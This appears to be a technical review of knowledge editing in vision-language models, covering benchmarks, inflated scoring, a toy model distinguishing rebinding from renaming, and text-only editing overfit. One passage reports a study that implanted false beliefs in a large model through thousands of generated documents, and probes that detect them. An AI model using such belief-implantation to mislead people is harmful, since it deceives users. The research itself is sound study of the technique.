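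Cheng and colleagues, whose MMEdit was the first benchmark in this field, reported both exact match and token accuracy, which can differ widely. When they fine-tuned the last language layer of MiniGPT-4 to correct answers about images, token accuracy was 70.08% and exact match was 0.10%. For the memory-based method SERAC, the figures were 99.96% and 99.90%. Token accuracy alone would have hidden that fine-tuning almost never produced the right answer.

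### How much the scoring inflates success

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, measured the effect on text-only models. They built QAEdit, a set of 19,249 ordinary factual questions, edited Llama-2-7b-chat on the ones it had answered wrongly, and asked it those questions again under normal conditions. Six editing methods averaged 38.5% success, compared with roughly 96% under the usual scoring. Changing only the evaluation on ZsRE, an older benchmark, lowered average reliability over three models from 95.6% to 43.8%, so the new questions were not the main cause of the drop.

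They also changed the conditions separately, using Llama-3-8b and 3,000 QAEdit questions. The table arranges their results so that each row changes one condition and keeps the changes from the rows above. FT-M is a form of fine-tuning. ROME and MEMIT change MLP weights that causal tests have linked to a fact. GRACE and WISE store edits in added parameters. The last column is the unweighted average of the five methods.

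| Conditions | FT-M | ROME | MEMIT | GRACE | WISE | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual scoring: question alone, teacher forcing, token accuracy | 100.0 | 98.5 | 96.5 | 99.8 | 90.8 | 97.1 |
| Add task instructions to the prompt | 93.7 | 93.0 | 90.7 | 41.2 | 83.8 | 80.5 |
| Let the model use its own earlier tokens | 80.0 | 85.1 | 78.6 | 3.6 | 59.2 | 61.3 |
| Have a language model judge the answer as right or wrong | 75.1 | 78.3 | 70.4 | 0.3 | 48.2 | 54.5 |
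| Let the answer run until the model stops | 52.8 | 55.6 | 52.9 | 0.0 | 10.8 | 34.4 |

Removing teacher forcing lowers the score by 19 points here, but by only 4 when the prompt is the question alone, because the methods had fitted that exact prompt so closely that they rarely made a first mistake. The largest loss in that setting comes from letting the answer continue past the length of the target, which lowers the average from 91% to 30%. Teacher forcing normally hides this problem too, since it stops the output at that length.

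Some of these long answers may not be failed edits. When asked who received the first Nobel Prize in physics, one edited model answered "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" and then kept repeating the name. It had learned the name but could no longer end its answer. In other cases the extra text was false, as when a model said that April Fools' Day ends on "April 1st" and then added "ends at noon on April 2nd". Users could reasonably complain about both answers, but only the second casts much doubt on which fact the model had learned.

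Yang and colleagues did not test vision-language models, so their 38.5% cannot be taken as a reliability figure for them. But the scoring rule is the same, and there is no obvious reason an image in the prompt would remove the problem.

### MMEdit and VLKEB

MMEdit has two tasks, editing answers about images (2,093 test edits) and editing image captions (1,000). Cheng and colleagues took the edits from cases that the model BLIP-2 handled badly. To test generality, they used a language model to reword the questions and Stable Diffusion, an image generator, to make a new picture from each image's caption. They did not test portability.

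Several of MMEdit's main findings have held up. With MEND, BLIP-2 reached 98.5% exact match on edited questions and kept 96.7% of its answers to unrelated image questions. With SERAC and in-context editing (IKE), it did slightly better on the edits, at 99.9% and 99.7%, but kept only 2.9% and 2.5% of its answers to the unrelated questions.

In VLKEB, Huang and colleagues replaced the generated pictures used to test image generality, which did not always show the same thing as the original, with similar pictures of the same entity. They found these with the vision encoder CLIP, then checked each pair by hand. They also made the image locality test harder by choosing unrelated pictures that resemble the edited ones and asking similarly worded questions about them. The benchmark has 8,174 edits, 3,174 of them for testing, and 4,819 portability questions.

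These are the results for LLaVA-1.5, in per cent.

| Method | Reliability | Text generality | Image generality | Text locality | Image locality | Portability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, language side | 99.6 | 99.4 | 99.3 | 86.3 | 29.2 | 30.2 |
| Fine-tuning, vision side | 99.8 | 99.1 | 97.6 | 100.0 | 18.8 | 54.4 |
| KE | 99.1 | 97.6 | 98.7 | 77.4 | 15.3 | 48.6 |
| IKE | 100.0 | 99.7 | 100.0 | 68.7 | 14.3 | 63.3 |
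| SERAC | 99.9 | 99.8 | 99.9 | 100.0 | 1.9 | 45.0 |
| MEND | 99.5 | 99.2 | 99.5 | 99.4 | 90.1 | 40.4 |

The methods differ little on reliability and generality but sharply on image locality. After a SERAC edit, hardly any answers about similar pictures stay the same, while MEND leaves nine in ten unchanged. MEND therefore looks nearly ideal on these metrics.

Huang and colleagues also tested LLaVA on the portability questions before any edit, and it scored 40.38%. After a MEND edit it scored 40.39%, so the edits changed the name almost every time but made no measurable difference to the model's answers about the person's life. Fine-tuning the last language layer lowered the score by about ten points. Fine-tuning the projector raised it by about 14 points and IKE raised it by 23, though an IKE prompt contains the new name in words, and a model can look up facts about a name without recognising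 anyone in the picture.

Low portability could also mean that the model never knew the fact about the new entity, so Huang and colleagues tried supplying it. In their example, the main edit relabels a picture as the actor Andre Braugher, and a further edit teaches the model that Braugher was born in Chicago. They then ask the model where the person in the picture was born. Portability on LLaVA rose from 40.4% to 70.7% with MEND and from 30.2% to 74.8% with language-side fine-tuning.

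Some of this gain can be explained more simply, without assuming that missing facts were the obstacle. Huang and colleagues examined SERAC, whose score rose from 45.0% to 72.8%, and found that for some questions it had retrieved the stored edit about the birthplace but not the one about the picture. The retrieved edit contained the answer, so the model did not need to identify the person in the photograph. Models edited with MEND or fine-tuning might have learned something similar, such as answering "Chicago" to any question about a birthplace. Asking the same question about a picture of someone else would help show whether they had.

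### MMKE-Bench

By 2025, fine-tuning alone scored close to the maximum on VLKEB's reliability measure. In response, *MMKE-Bench* (Du, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) used short descriptions as edits instead of single names. Its 2,940 descriptions cover entities, visual meanings such as a referee's offside signal, and personal information such as a user's favourite toy. Each reliability question is about one detail of a description, and answering it is harder than repeating a name.

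Scores were much lower. On LLaVA-1.5, IKE scored highest on reliability questions with an image, averaging 61.5% over the three kinds of knowledge. Language-side fine-tuning averaged 48.5% and MEND 46.3%. Among the methods that Du and colleagues highlight, average portability ranged from 22.9% for language-side fine-tuning to 33.4% for IKE.

SERAC's rise in image locality from 1.9% on VLKEB to 99.7% here is almost certainly not a great improvement. Du and colleagues include a set of text-only reliability questions. Fine-tuning the projector cannot affect the answers to these, because text does not pass through it, so that method's score on them is the unedited model's score. For entities on LLaVA, that score was 35.72%, and SERAC's was 35.70%. The two scores are just as close on BLIP-2 (20.89% and 20.90%) and MiniGPT-4 (31.89% and 31.88%). SERAC seems to have left nearly every question to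 the original model, which would explain its high locality.

The portability score for entities has a different limitation in that it does not test recognition. Its questions are text-only and name the entity, as in "In which year was the builder of the Eiffel Tower born?" They test whether a changed fact about the Eiffel Tower carries over to another fact. For visual meanings and personal items, Du and colleagues place two pictures side by side and ask, for example, what colour top the referee making the offside signal is wearing. LLaVA's scores for visual meanings were low, at 26.1% with IKE and 14.5% with language-side fine-tuning.

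All three models in these experiments date from 2023, as do the five in VLKEB.

### Cultural edits on newer models

The best recent evidence comes from CulturalBind, a benchmark by Nikandrou and colleagues with 1,090 cultural concepts and 3,216 images. They edit only concepts that a model fails to recognise, and always to give the true name, because, as described earlier, a counterfactual edit can leave some questions without a correct answer.

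The same difficulty can affect questions about the edited picture itself. Huang and colleagues give the example of relabelling a photograph of Lionel Messi as Cristiano Ronaldo. If Messi is wearing an Argentina shirt and the question is which country he plays for, the shirt supports Argentina but the edit supports Portugal. A model that answers "Argentina" may be reading the picture correctly. A corrective edit avoids this conflict because the picture and the new name agree.

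CulturalBind also makes image generality more demanding than VLKEB does. The second picture shows a different example of the concept, perhaps a nadaswaram by another maker in another setting, rather than the same person or place. Nikandrou and colleagues used an image encoder to measure the similarity of the paired pictures, which averaged 0.756 in CulturalBind and 0.853 in VLKEB.

The table gives results for single edits to Qwen3-VL (8 billion parameters) and Gemma 3 (12 billion), in that order. WISE-T is a version of WISE that uses text to decide when an edit applies.

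| Method | Reliability | Image generality | Image locality | Image portability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, projector | 98.7 / 99.4 | 22.6 / 22.5 | 78.2 / 73.2 | 20.6 / 20.7 |
| Fine-tuning, last language layer | 100.0 / 100.0 | 70.3 / 62.4 | 84.4 / 82.7 | 15.6 / 17.4 |
| IKE | 96.8 / 99.4 | 96.4 / 99.4 | 29.9 / 26.5 | 23.2 / 28.1 |
| MEND | 93.1 / 86.6 | 85.9 / 62.7 | 80.8 / 80.2 | 13.8 / 15.9 |
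| GRACE | 100.0 / 98.7 | 6.4 / 9.9 | 99.2 / 91.2 | 17.0 / 19.4 |
| WISE-T | 100.0 / 99.5 | 96.1 / 88.7 | 57.4 / 44.0 | 14.2 / 7.6 |

High reliability with low portability is thus not limited to 2023 models or false targets. On image generality, however, projector fine-tuning scored 97.6% on VLKEB with LLaVA but under 23% here. The comparison is rough because the models, edits and pictures all differ, but it suggests that VLKEB's near-perfect scores are weak evidence that a model has learned what a kind of thing looks like.

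Image portability is the score most directly related to binding. A typical question shows the nadaswaram and asks in which region people commonly play "this wind instrument" at weddings. A useful baseline is how often the model answers correctly when the question names the instrument instead of showing it. Across all the concepts in CulturalBind, the unedited models answered 39.3% (Qwen3-VL) and 43.1% (Gemma 3) of these text-only questions correctly. No editing method came near those figures on image portability. The comparison is a little unfair, since the edited concepts are ones the model had failed to recognise and it may know less about them.

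Nikandrou and colleagues also compared a sample of answers before and after editing. Of Gemma 3's sampled answers to image portability questions, 40 went from wrong to right, 25 from right to wrong, and 370 stayed the same. If the edits had connected the picture to what the model already knew about the concept, many more answers should have changed.

Their text portability score is weaker evidence. It is based on text-only questions about a concept's appearance, and every method scored low, at 7% to 22%. A faithful change to an image-entity binding should leave text-only answers alone, so a low score mostly reflects gaps in the models' knowledge before the edit, although Nikandrou and colleagues count it as a failure to integrate the edit with the model's other knowledge. Projector fine-tuning, which cannot change text-only answers, scored 21.3% on Qwen3-VL and 22.0% on Gemma 3, and no other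 method did better on either model. Only a score below that level would suggest that an edit had done harm, and WISE-T scored 12.1% on Gemma 3.

All of these results are for single edits, with the model restored after each one. When Nikandrou and colleagues applied edits one after another, performance dropped sharply by the fiftieth. After 250 edits, fine-tuning the last language layer brought the average of the scores close to zero on both sizes of Qwen3-VL. Huang and colleagues found that MEND broke down completely on LLaVA after about 20 successive edits. MEND's editor learns from the original weights, and its predictions stop being useful once those weights have changed.

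### How far to trust the test items

Portability is the only standard score that tests whether an edited model applies the right facts to a new name, so the wording of its questions matters. Some of VLKEB's questions are seriously flawed. For the edit from Tipperary to Waterford, the question asks about the political leadership of "the area neighboring the location shown in the picture". The expected answer lists parties and politicians associated with Waterford, which borders Tipperary. A model that still recognises Tipperary can therefore answer correctly without any edit, whereas a model that now takes the picture to show Waterford should answer about one of Waterford's neighbours, and would probably lose marks.

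The Webb question has a milder form of the same problem. It asks where "the person associated with the individual in the picture" died, which literally means someone other than the man in the photograph. A model that still identifies the man as Webb, but has learned to associate Cotten with him, would be correct to answer "Los Angeles". The phrase may come from the way Huang and colleagues generated the questions. They gave GPT-4 each edit as a pair, such as "(Christina Aguilera; Katy Perry)", followed by facts about the second person, and GPT-4 may sometimes have assumed that the two people were connected.

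Of the five cases that Wu and colleagues set out in full, only these two have the problem. Five cases are too few to estimate how common it is in the benchmark. Where it occurs, the wrong kind of change raises the portability score, so the score may overstate how well some edits worked.

Locality depends just as heavily on which inputs count as unrelated. Ma and colleagues object that the usual tests use only distant ones, and propose two scores based on other questions from the same dataset as the edit. The Knowledge Preservation Index checks whether the model still correctly answers questions it got right before the edit, such as identifying a gorilla after its answer about a parrot has been corrected. This is useful because damage is more likely close to the edit. The Knowledge Generalization Index rewards an edit for fixing other questions that the model used to get wrong. It is harder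 to interpret, because there is no reason to expect that correcting an answer about one parrot will improve answers about most other pictures.

With these cautions, the scores support some conclusions. Existing methods can reliably attach a new name to a picture, at least for one edit at a time and under lenient scoring. They differ greatly in how much they disturb answers about similar pictures. In both old and new models, the edit usually carries over few of the facts that go with the new name. These conclusions don't settle what the model takes the picture to show after such an edit. None of the six scores in the opening table includes a text-only question about Jack Webb, but EC-Bench adds such a question.

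## Why the right answer does not settle what changed inside

An edited model that outputs "Joseph Cotten" for the man in the photograph could have changed in several ways, most of them wrong. A toy model small enough to work through by hand shows how the wrong changes can still produce the right answer, and which questions would reveal them.

### Four changes that produce the same name

The earlier two-step picture had a binding b(i) and a fact r(e), which here is an entity's best-known role. We add only a name, n(e), the words the model uses for entity e. When asked who is in a photograph, the model answers n(b(i)). When a question names someone, we assume the model finds the right entity from the text and applies n or r directly.

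Before the edit, b(photograph) is Webb, n(Webb) is "Jack Webb" and r(Webb) is "Joe Friday". The edit requires only that n(b(photograph)) become "Joseph Cotten". At least four changes achieve this:

- **Rebinding** sets b(photograph) to Cotten and leaves n and r alone.
- **Renaming** sets n(Webb) to "Joseph Cotten". The model still takes the photograph to show Webb, but calls him by another man's name.
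- **A patch** leaves all three functions alone and adds an exception: if the question is who appears in this one image, answer "Joseph Cotten".
- **A blanket answer** returns "Joseph Cotten" to any question about who someone is.

| Probe | Rebinding | Renaming | Patch | Blanket answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is the actor featured in this image? | Joseph Cotten | Joseph Cotten | Joseph Cotten | Joseph Cotten |
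| Who is the actor Jack Webb? (text only) | Jack Webb | Joseph Cotten | Jack Webb | Joseph Cotten |
| Which role is the man in this image best known for? | Holly Martins | Joe Friday | Joe Friday | Joe Friday |
| Who is the actor Lily Tomlin? (text only) | Lily Tomlin | Lily Tomlin | Lily Tomlin | Joseph Cotten |

All four changes produce the same answer to the edit question, but the answers to the other three probes, taken together, distinguish them. Wu and colleagues argue that current methods mostly produce something like renaming, in which the model still recognizes Webb but has learned to call him Cotten.

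Counting the possibilities shows how much each question rules out. Suppose there are only three actors, Webb, Cotten and Tomlin, and three names. The 3 possible values of b(photograph) and 27 possible naming functions make 81 combinations, and 27 of these answer the edit question correctly. Of those 27, 6 also give the right answer to "Who is the actor Jack Webb?" Only one of those 6, rebinding, also gives the right answer about Tomlin.

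The count omits the patch, so it does not show that output tests succeed completely. A patch is an extra mechanism, not a setting of b or n, and it passes all three identity questions. Outputs therefore reveal the internal change only given some assumption about what the network might contain, and a network with seven billion parameters has room for a great many exceptions.

The standard scores separate the four changes only in part.

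| Score | Rebinding | Renaming | Patch | Blanket answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Text generality | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Image generality | Pass if it covers other photographs of Webb | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Text locality | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail only on questions about who someone is |
| Image locality | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Portability | Pass if the model knows the fact | Fail | Fail | Fail |

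Renaming passes the image generality test because the model still recognises Webb in the second photograph and outputs his new name. Rebinding a single image file would fail that test, but a rebinding that covers Webb's other photographs would pass it, and only the portability test distinguishes that from renaming.

In Huang and colleagues' experiments, MEND's scores on LLaVA-1.5 are high on everything except portability, much like the renaming column. But a patch broad enough to cover several photographs would produce the same scores. The text-only question about Webb would distinguish between these two explanations. Wu and colleagues found that most methods greatly increased wrong answers to questions of that kind.

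### Why an edit in the last layers may take a shortcut

MEND, KE and language-side fine-tuning change deep layers by default. If the model recognises Webb before those layers, b has already had its effect by the time the edit can act. The edit can still change the name that follows or add an exception. This is a hypothesis, but the arithmetic of a gradient step makes it plausible.

Suppose the vector reaching layer 31 has three elements. The first is 1 if the entity is Webb, the second is 1 if the question asks who someone is, and the third is 1 if there is an image. The edit question then gives u = (1, 1, 1). As in the earlier toy gradient, one step of fine-tuning shifts the output for any input v in proportion to u·v, which is 3 for the edit question.

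For "Who is the actor Jack Webb?", v is (1, 1, 0) and u·v is 2, so this question gets two-thirds of the push towards "Joseph Cotten". The question about Lily Tomlin, with v = (0, 1, 0), gets a third. The question about the man's best-known role, with v = (1, 0, 1), gets two-thirds, even though a person's name would make no sense as an answer. Whether each answer changes depends on how strongly the model preferred its old one.

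MEND can replace u with a better vector. Its training penalises changes to answers about unrelated pictures, which favours a vector like (3, 0, 0), with zeros in the second and third elements. This vector still gives the full push on the edit question and none on questions about other people. But it also gives the full push on "Who is the actor Jack Webb?", and the training data would include a question like that only by chance.

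Changing these three numbers cannot turn Webb into Cotten, because the first element comes from earlier layers. A late edit could imitate rebinding only by storing Cotten's facts a second time, so that the model answers "Holly Martins", "Los Angeles" and so on whenever Webb's photograph appears. A loss computed only from the name does not train the model to do this.

Real vectors have thousands of elements, and some models may still be recognising the person in the late layers. Wu and colleagues say only that deep edits "likely" leave the binding intact. An early edit does not guarantee rebinding either, because even a changed projector only has to trigger Cotten's name. Researchers can test the hypothesis directly by measuring where recognition happens and by changing where they make the edit.

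### Overfitting in text-only editing

Text-only models show a related failure. In *Uncovering Overfitting in Large Language Model Editing*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2024) edited models to output "Steve Jobs" as the founder of Microsoft. When given a question about which college the founder of Microsoft attended, an edited model could also output "Steve Jobs". They call this "editing overfit", meaning that the target answer becomes too probable on questions that merely share a subject or relation with the edit.

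The table gives the average probability, in per cent, that GPT-J assigned to the edit's target on questions where the target was wrong. GPT-J is a 6-billion-parameter model from 2021. ROME rewrites MLP weights in one layer. Zhang and colleagues propose LTI as a remedy.

| Model | Which college did Microsoft's founder attend? | When was Microsoft founded? | Who founded Amazon? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
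| Fine-tuning | 42.5 | 37.5 | 56.5 |
| MEND | 3.9 | 12.1 | 13.3 |
| ROME | 41.0 | 54.2 | 2.5 |
| ROME with LTI | 11.1 | 10.2 | 0.7 |

Each column heading is one example of a type of question. ROME mostly attached the new answer to the subject, so the edited model also answered "Steve Jobs" to other questions about Microsoft, but rarely to questions about Amazon. Fine-tuning attached it to the relation as well, so the model came close to giving the same answer to every question. MEND's lower figures are less impressive than they look because its edits often failed on reworded questions.

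A simpler test uses negation. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, edited models to say that the mother language of the French actress Danielle Darrieux was English, then asked them to complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not". Many still answered "English". With MEMIT, a relative of ROME that spreads the edit over several layers, Llama-3-8B gave the edited answer on 98.2% of ordinary prompts and 69.4% of negated ones in one dataset. In another dataset the figures were 77.5% and 6.2%, so the failure rate varies widely. Some of the failures may come from a weakness at negation that the models had before the edit.

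Liu and colleagues compare editing to an adversarial attack, which seeks the smallest change to an input that forces a chosen output. Both favor whatever change most easily produces the desired output, even if it has nothing to do with meaning. Their second test asked the edited model whether the new statement was true or false. On the first dataset, Qwen2.5-7B edited with MEMIT gave the target answer on 93.4% of ordinary prompts but judged only 37.3% of the statements correctly. They concede that passing both tests would not prove an edit sound.

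### If every output were specified

A defender of output objectives can reply that these are all output failures, and that they would disappear if the objective specified more answers. If it specified the right answer to every possible question about every possible image, and the edited model gave all of them, would any difference that matters remain?

If a patch were large enough to list every fact about Cotten under Webb's photograph, the model would give exactly the same answers as it would after rebinding, so nobody could tell the two edits apart just by asking it questions.

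The difference appears when someone edits the model again. Suppose a developer later changes r(Cotten) to Jedediah Leland, having decided that this role in *Citizen Kane* is Cotten's best known. If the first edit was a rebinding, the answer about the photograph changes too, because the model computes it as r(b(photograph)). With the giant patch, the answer about the photograph remains "Holly Martins", even though the answer to questions that name Cotten is now "Jedediah Leland".

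*Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) states that two representations can look the same to an observer and still respond differently to intervention. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) illustrates this with small networks that draw pictures. Each network takes a pixel's coordinates and returns its colour, so the picture shows the network's entire behaviour. A conventionally trained network can draw a symmetrical skull while representing the two sides through separate, entangled pathways. This can't be seen in the picture, but it can be detected by making small changes to the weights.

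Edited language models provide similar evidence. In *One Mask to Rule Them All*, Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) trained a single mask to undo many different ROME or MEMIT edits by zeroing some weights in an edited layer. The mask removed between 4.5% and 15.3% of the layer's weights, depending on the method and model. On edits not used in training, the models then preferred the old fact to the new one in 68% to 82% of cases. One mask cannot contain the old answers to 1,700 unseen edits, so the rest of the network must still have held the old facts, which the edits had only suppressed.

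The models in that experiment had 1.5 to 7 billion parameters and took only text. If Webb's old binding similarly survived an edit in a vision-language model, that would matter to a developer who plans further edits or fine-tuning, and especially to one who edits for privacy and wants the binding gone. It would matter much less to someone who won't change the model again.

In practice nobody can specify every output. The model's answers to unlisted questions depend on its internal mechanism, so that mechanism matters even to someone who cares only about answers.

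### Broader questions or internal constraints

One remedy is to train on more of the answers that ought to change. *PropMEND* (Liu, Durrett and Choi, 2025) does this for text by replacing the reworded questions in MEND's training with questions whose answers depend on the new fact. For example, after learning that Keir Starmer is the UK's prime minister, the model should be able to give the prime minister's date of birth.

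The test used a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and questions whose answers did not appear in the edit. The unedited model scored 9.2%. With the same training set and the same layers, MEND scored 8.2% and PropMEND 19.3%, so the broader objective improved the score. A different choice of layers raised PropMEND to 22.4%, which only matched the result of putting the new fact in the prompt. On a second, synthetic dataset, accuracy fell from 64.0% on familiar kinds of question to 17.7% in the hardest test, which used unfamiliar entities and relations. The editor had apparently learned more about particular relations than about how facts carry over in general.

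Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 generated documents per false fact, such as the claim that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F. The training had no internal constraint, yet the model usually applied the claim in related tasks and defended it when challenged. AlphaEdit, a more targeted method that changes selected weights, did poorly. This is good evidence that enough output training can produce deep changes, although 40,000 documents is far more training than ten gradient steps on one photograph.

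Slocum and colleagues also used probes, small classifiers that read a model's activations. A standard truth probe classed most of the implanted claims as true. A probe trained specifically to find false implanted claims, on a smaller 8-billion-parameter model, still identified most of them, except the most plausible. Internal evidence can also mislead, because the standard probe classed claims as true even when the model had merely received them in a prompt, and the model often abandoned those claims when challenged.

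The choice of extra training questions matters as much as their number. When Zhang and colleagues added reworded versions of the edit to MEMIT's training, the model did worse on every overfitting test. When they added other facts about the same subject, such as where Microsoft has its headquarters, it did better on all of them. For the Webb edit, adding more wordings of "Who is this?" would probably strengthen whatever shortcut the model had found, whereas adding text-only questions about Webb would penalize renaming.

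Their remedy, LTI, combines an internal constraint with output constraints. They first give the unedited model the new fact in its prompt and record how the model represents the subject. The edit must then reproduce that representation without the fact in the prompt, match the prompted model's output probabilities, and make the new answer likely. In the table above, this cut ROME's leakage of a wrong answer on the college question from 41.0% to 11.1%, but it did not make the correct college more likely, since that probability went from 18.0% to 17.2%.

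The internal constraint contributed little by itself, since LTI without the term that matched output probabilities performed about as badly as plain ROME. When the term that matched the subject's representation was removed instead, LTI still improved on ROME, though by less than the full version did. This is one experiment on older text-only models, but it is evidence against treating output objectives and internal constraints as rivals.

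An internal constraint also has to act in the right place, which is hard to find. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, used causal tracing, which corrupts the subject's name in the input, then restores the activations at particular layers and measures how far this recovers the right answer. For 652 facts in GPT-J, the size of this recovery was essentially unrelated to how well an edit at the same layer worked. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in ROME's success, and adding the tracing result raised this to only 94.8%.

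This is a reason not to choose an edit location from tracing alone. But an edit counted as successful here if it made the target answer more probable, and the additional scores covered rewordings and neighbouring subjects. Renaming and rebinding could both score well on such measures, so location may still affect which of them occurs.

### What the correct edit would be

We have assumed so far that rebinding is the right change. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, question whether an edit request determines a right change. They treat editing as belief revision, the philosophical problem of how a rational agent should adjust its beliefs when it learns something new. One of their examples is the new fact that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots, which does not determine whether both are American, both Canadian, or both something else.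 They also object that edit requests come without context, such as a source or a reason.

The objection applies to photographs too. Suppose a model identifies a picture of a young boxer as Cassius Clay, and a developer edits the answer to "Muhammad Ali". Clay took that name in 1964, so renaming is the right change, and "Muhammad Ali" is also a good answer to the text-only question "Who is Cassius Clay?" Like the Webb request, this one consists of an image, a question and a new name. A method that always forced a change in the binding would get this case wrong. Someone has to specify which answers should change before an internal constraint can enforce the right link.

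Output training can fail even when the target is well defined. Hase and colleagues trained an 83-million-parameter model on text about an artificial world with related facts. For instance, where someone studied affects their likely occupation. A Bayesian model, which updates probabilities by fixed rules, supplied the correct answers after each edit, so the target was clear. The edited model always gave the new answer to the edited question. But when the edit should also have changed a second fact about the same person, the model gave the correct new answer only 1% of the time. A larger model might do better.

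Corrective edits to photographs, such as the one from Biden to Trump, avoid much of the philosophical difficulty because they don't require revising any facts about either man. Counterfactual edits such as Webb's depend on a convention, since the benchmark's designers intend the edit to change only the identity assigned to the photograph. Under that convention, a model that answers "Who is the actor Jack Webb?" with "Joseph Cotten" has failed the edit.

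## Tests for confusion between the old and the new entity

Wu and colleagues built EC-Bench, published in May 2026, around that text-only question about Webb. They took 1,545 counterfactual edits from VLKEB's test set and added three diagnostic scores to the usual ones. They ran six methods, one edit at a time: fine-tuning on the language side, fine-tuning on the vision side, KE, MEND, SERAC and in-context editing (IKE). They tested only models from 2023, namely LLaVA-1.5, MiniGPT-4, Qwen-VL and mPLUG-Owl2.

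### The three diagnostic questions

The test for entity identity confusion uses a question without an image. A language model, DeepSeek-Chat, replaces the reference to the picture in the edit question with the old entity's name, so "Who is the actor featured in this image?" becomes "Who is the actor Jack Webb?" The score is how often the edited model answers with the new entity, in this case "Joseph Cotten", so a high score is bad. Some of the rewritten questions are odd, such as "What band is Bee Gees?", where the only sensible answer repeats the name in the question.

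The test for old binding persistence uses the photograph again. DeepSeek-Chat picks a relation on which the two entities should differ and writes a question with two options. For Webb, the vision-language model must answer with one letter whether the man in the image is best known for playing (A) Joe Friday or (B) Holly Martins. Option A always belongs to the old entity. The score is the share of questions answered "A", so a low score is good after an edit. One-letter answers avoid the partial credit that inflates other scores.

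New binding generalization uses 2,464 open-ended questions about the photograph, such as where the man died. The target answer is a fact about the new entity, so a high score is good. Wu and colleagues took these questions from VLKEB's portability set after some filtering. On LLaVA, some results barely differ from those Huang and colleagues reported. The unedited model scores 40.4% in both papers, and IKE scores 63.2%, compared with 63.3% in the earlier paper. Other results differ much more. Vision-side fine-tuning on mPLUG-Owl2 scores 52.3%, compared with 74.1% in the earlier paper. Since VLKEB already included this kind of question, the new evidence in EC-Bench comes mainly from the other two tests.

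The toy model with four possible changes gives a prediction for each test.

| Change | Entity identity confusion | Old binding persistence | New binding generalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebinding | No change | Falls | Rises, if the model knows the facts |
| Renaming | Rises | No change | No change |
| Patch | No change | No change | No change |
| Blanket answer | Rises | No change | No change |

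### Results on LLaVA-1.5

MEND does very badly on these tests, although it looked nearly ideal on most of the standard scores. It reaches 99.0% on the edited question, but confusion rises from 26.1% before editing to 97.2% afterwards. Old binding persistence hardly changes, from 92.2% to 92.1%, and new binding generalization falls slightly, from 40.4% to 38.8%. In the Webb case, such a model would output "Joseph Cotten" both when given the photograph and when given a text question about Jack Webb, but would still match the man in the photograph to Joe Friday.

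The 26.1% before editing comes mostly from token-level scoring, since hardly any unedited model would call Webb "Joseph Cotten". The 97.2% is harder to explain this way. If every target name had five tokens, a score 2.8 points below 100% would mean that at most 14% of the answers contained a wrong token. The other 86% or more would have every token right, so a model that always picks its most probable token would produce the whole name in those cases even without teacher forcing.

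Wu and colleagues also report the average probability that a model gives to each token of the target. The table lists these probabilities, in per cent, for all six methods on LLaVA.

| Method | Edited question | Confusion | Old binding persistence | New binding generalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 26.1 | 24.0 | 88.1 | 32.9 |
| Fine-tuning, language side | 99.4 | 98.8 | 68.6 | 29.3 |
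| Fine-tuning, vision side | 98.5 | 24.0 | 50.9 | 45.0 |
| KE | 97.8 | 92.1 | 88.0 | 35.9 |
| MEND | 98.5 | 96.3 | 88.0 | 36.7 |
| SERAC | 98.8 | 74.4 | 87.6 | 44.7 |
| IKE | 99.6 | 65.9 | 47.1 | 51.0 |

Five of the six methods greatly increase confusion. The sixth, vision-side fine-tuning, leaves it unchanged because it cannot affect text-only answers. IKE does best on new binding generalization by either measure. MEND gains a few points on that test by this measure but loses slightly by token accuracy, so the safest reading is that it made no clear difference.

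Wu and colleagues interpret these results as renaming. In their view, the edited model still recognizes the photograph as the old entity, and the edit has created a shortcut in the language model from the old entity to the new one's name. They describe the link from the image to the new entity as weak and hard to use for further reasoning.

### How far the other models agree

For MEND, the pattern holds on all four models. The table gives average token probabilities before and after the edit.

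| Model | Confusion | Old binding persistence | New binding generalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 24.0 → 96.3 | 88.1 → 88.0 | 32.9 → 36.7 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 27.3 → 91.9 | 49.8 → 51.1 | 31.5 → 35.6 |
| Qwen-VL | 19.1 → 63.4 | 56.6 → 57.8 | 25.9 → 28.8 |
| mPLUG-Owl2 | 24.4 → 75.9 | 82.1 → 82.0 | 37.9 → 38.9 |

Confusion rises sharply in every model, though much less in Qwen-VL. The good evidence that the old binding survives editing comes from LLaVA and mPLUG-Owl2. Before any edit, "A" is supposed to be the correct answer to every question, but MiniGPT-4 gives it a probability of only 49.8% and Qwen-VL 56.6%. Because the test barely detects the old binding in these two models before editing, it provides little evidence about whether the binding survived.

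Results for the other methods vary more. KE does not change persistence on LLaVA but halves it on MiniGPT-4, from 49.8% to 25.3%, with little improvement in new binding generalization. Language-side fine-tuning lowers persistence on Qwen-VL from 56.6% to 38.7%, also without making the model better at answering with facts about the new entity. IKE has the highest new binding generalization on every model.

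### Renaming or a blanket answer

MEND's results on LLaVA rule out a clean rebinding, which would have lowered persistence, and a narrow patch, which would not have changed the answer to the question about Webb. But renaming and the blanket answer would produce the same results on all three tests. The question about Lily Tomlin would distinguish them, but Wu and colleagues report no text-only identity question about anyone unrelated to the edit. A model that has learned to say "Joseph Cotten" whenever a question begins "Who is the actor" would score close to 100% on confusion without having linked Webb to Cotten.

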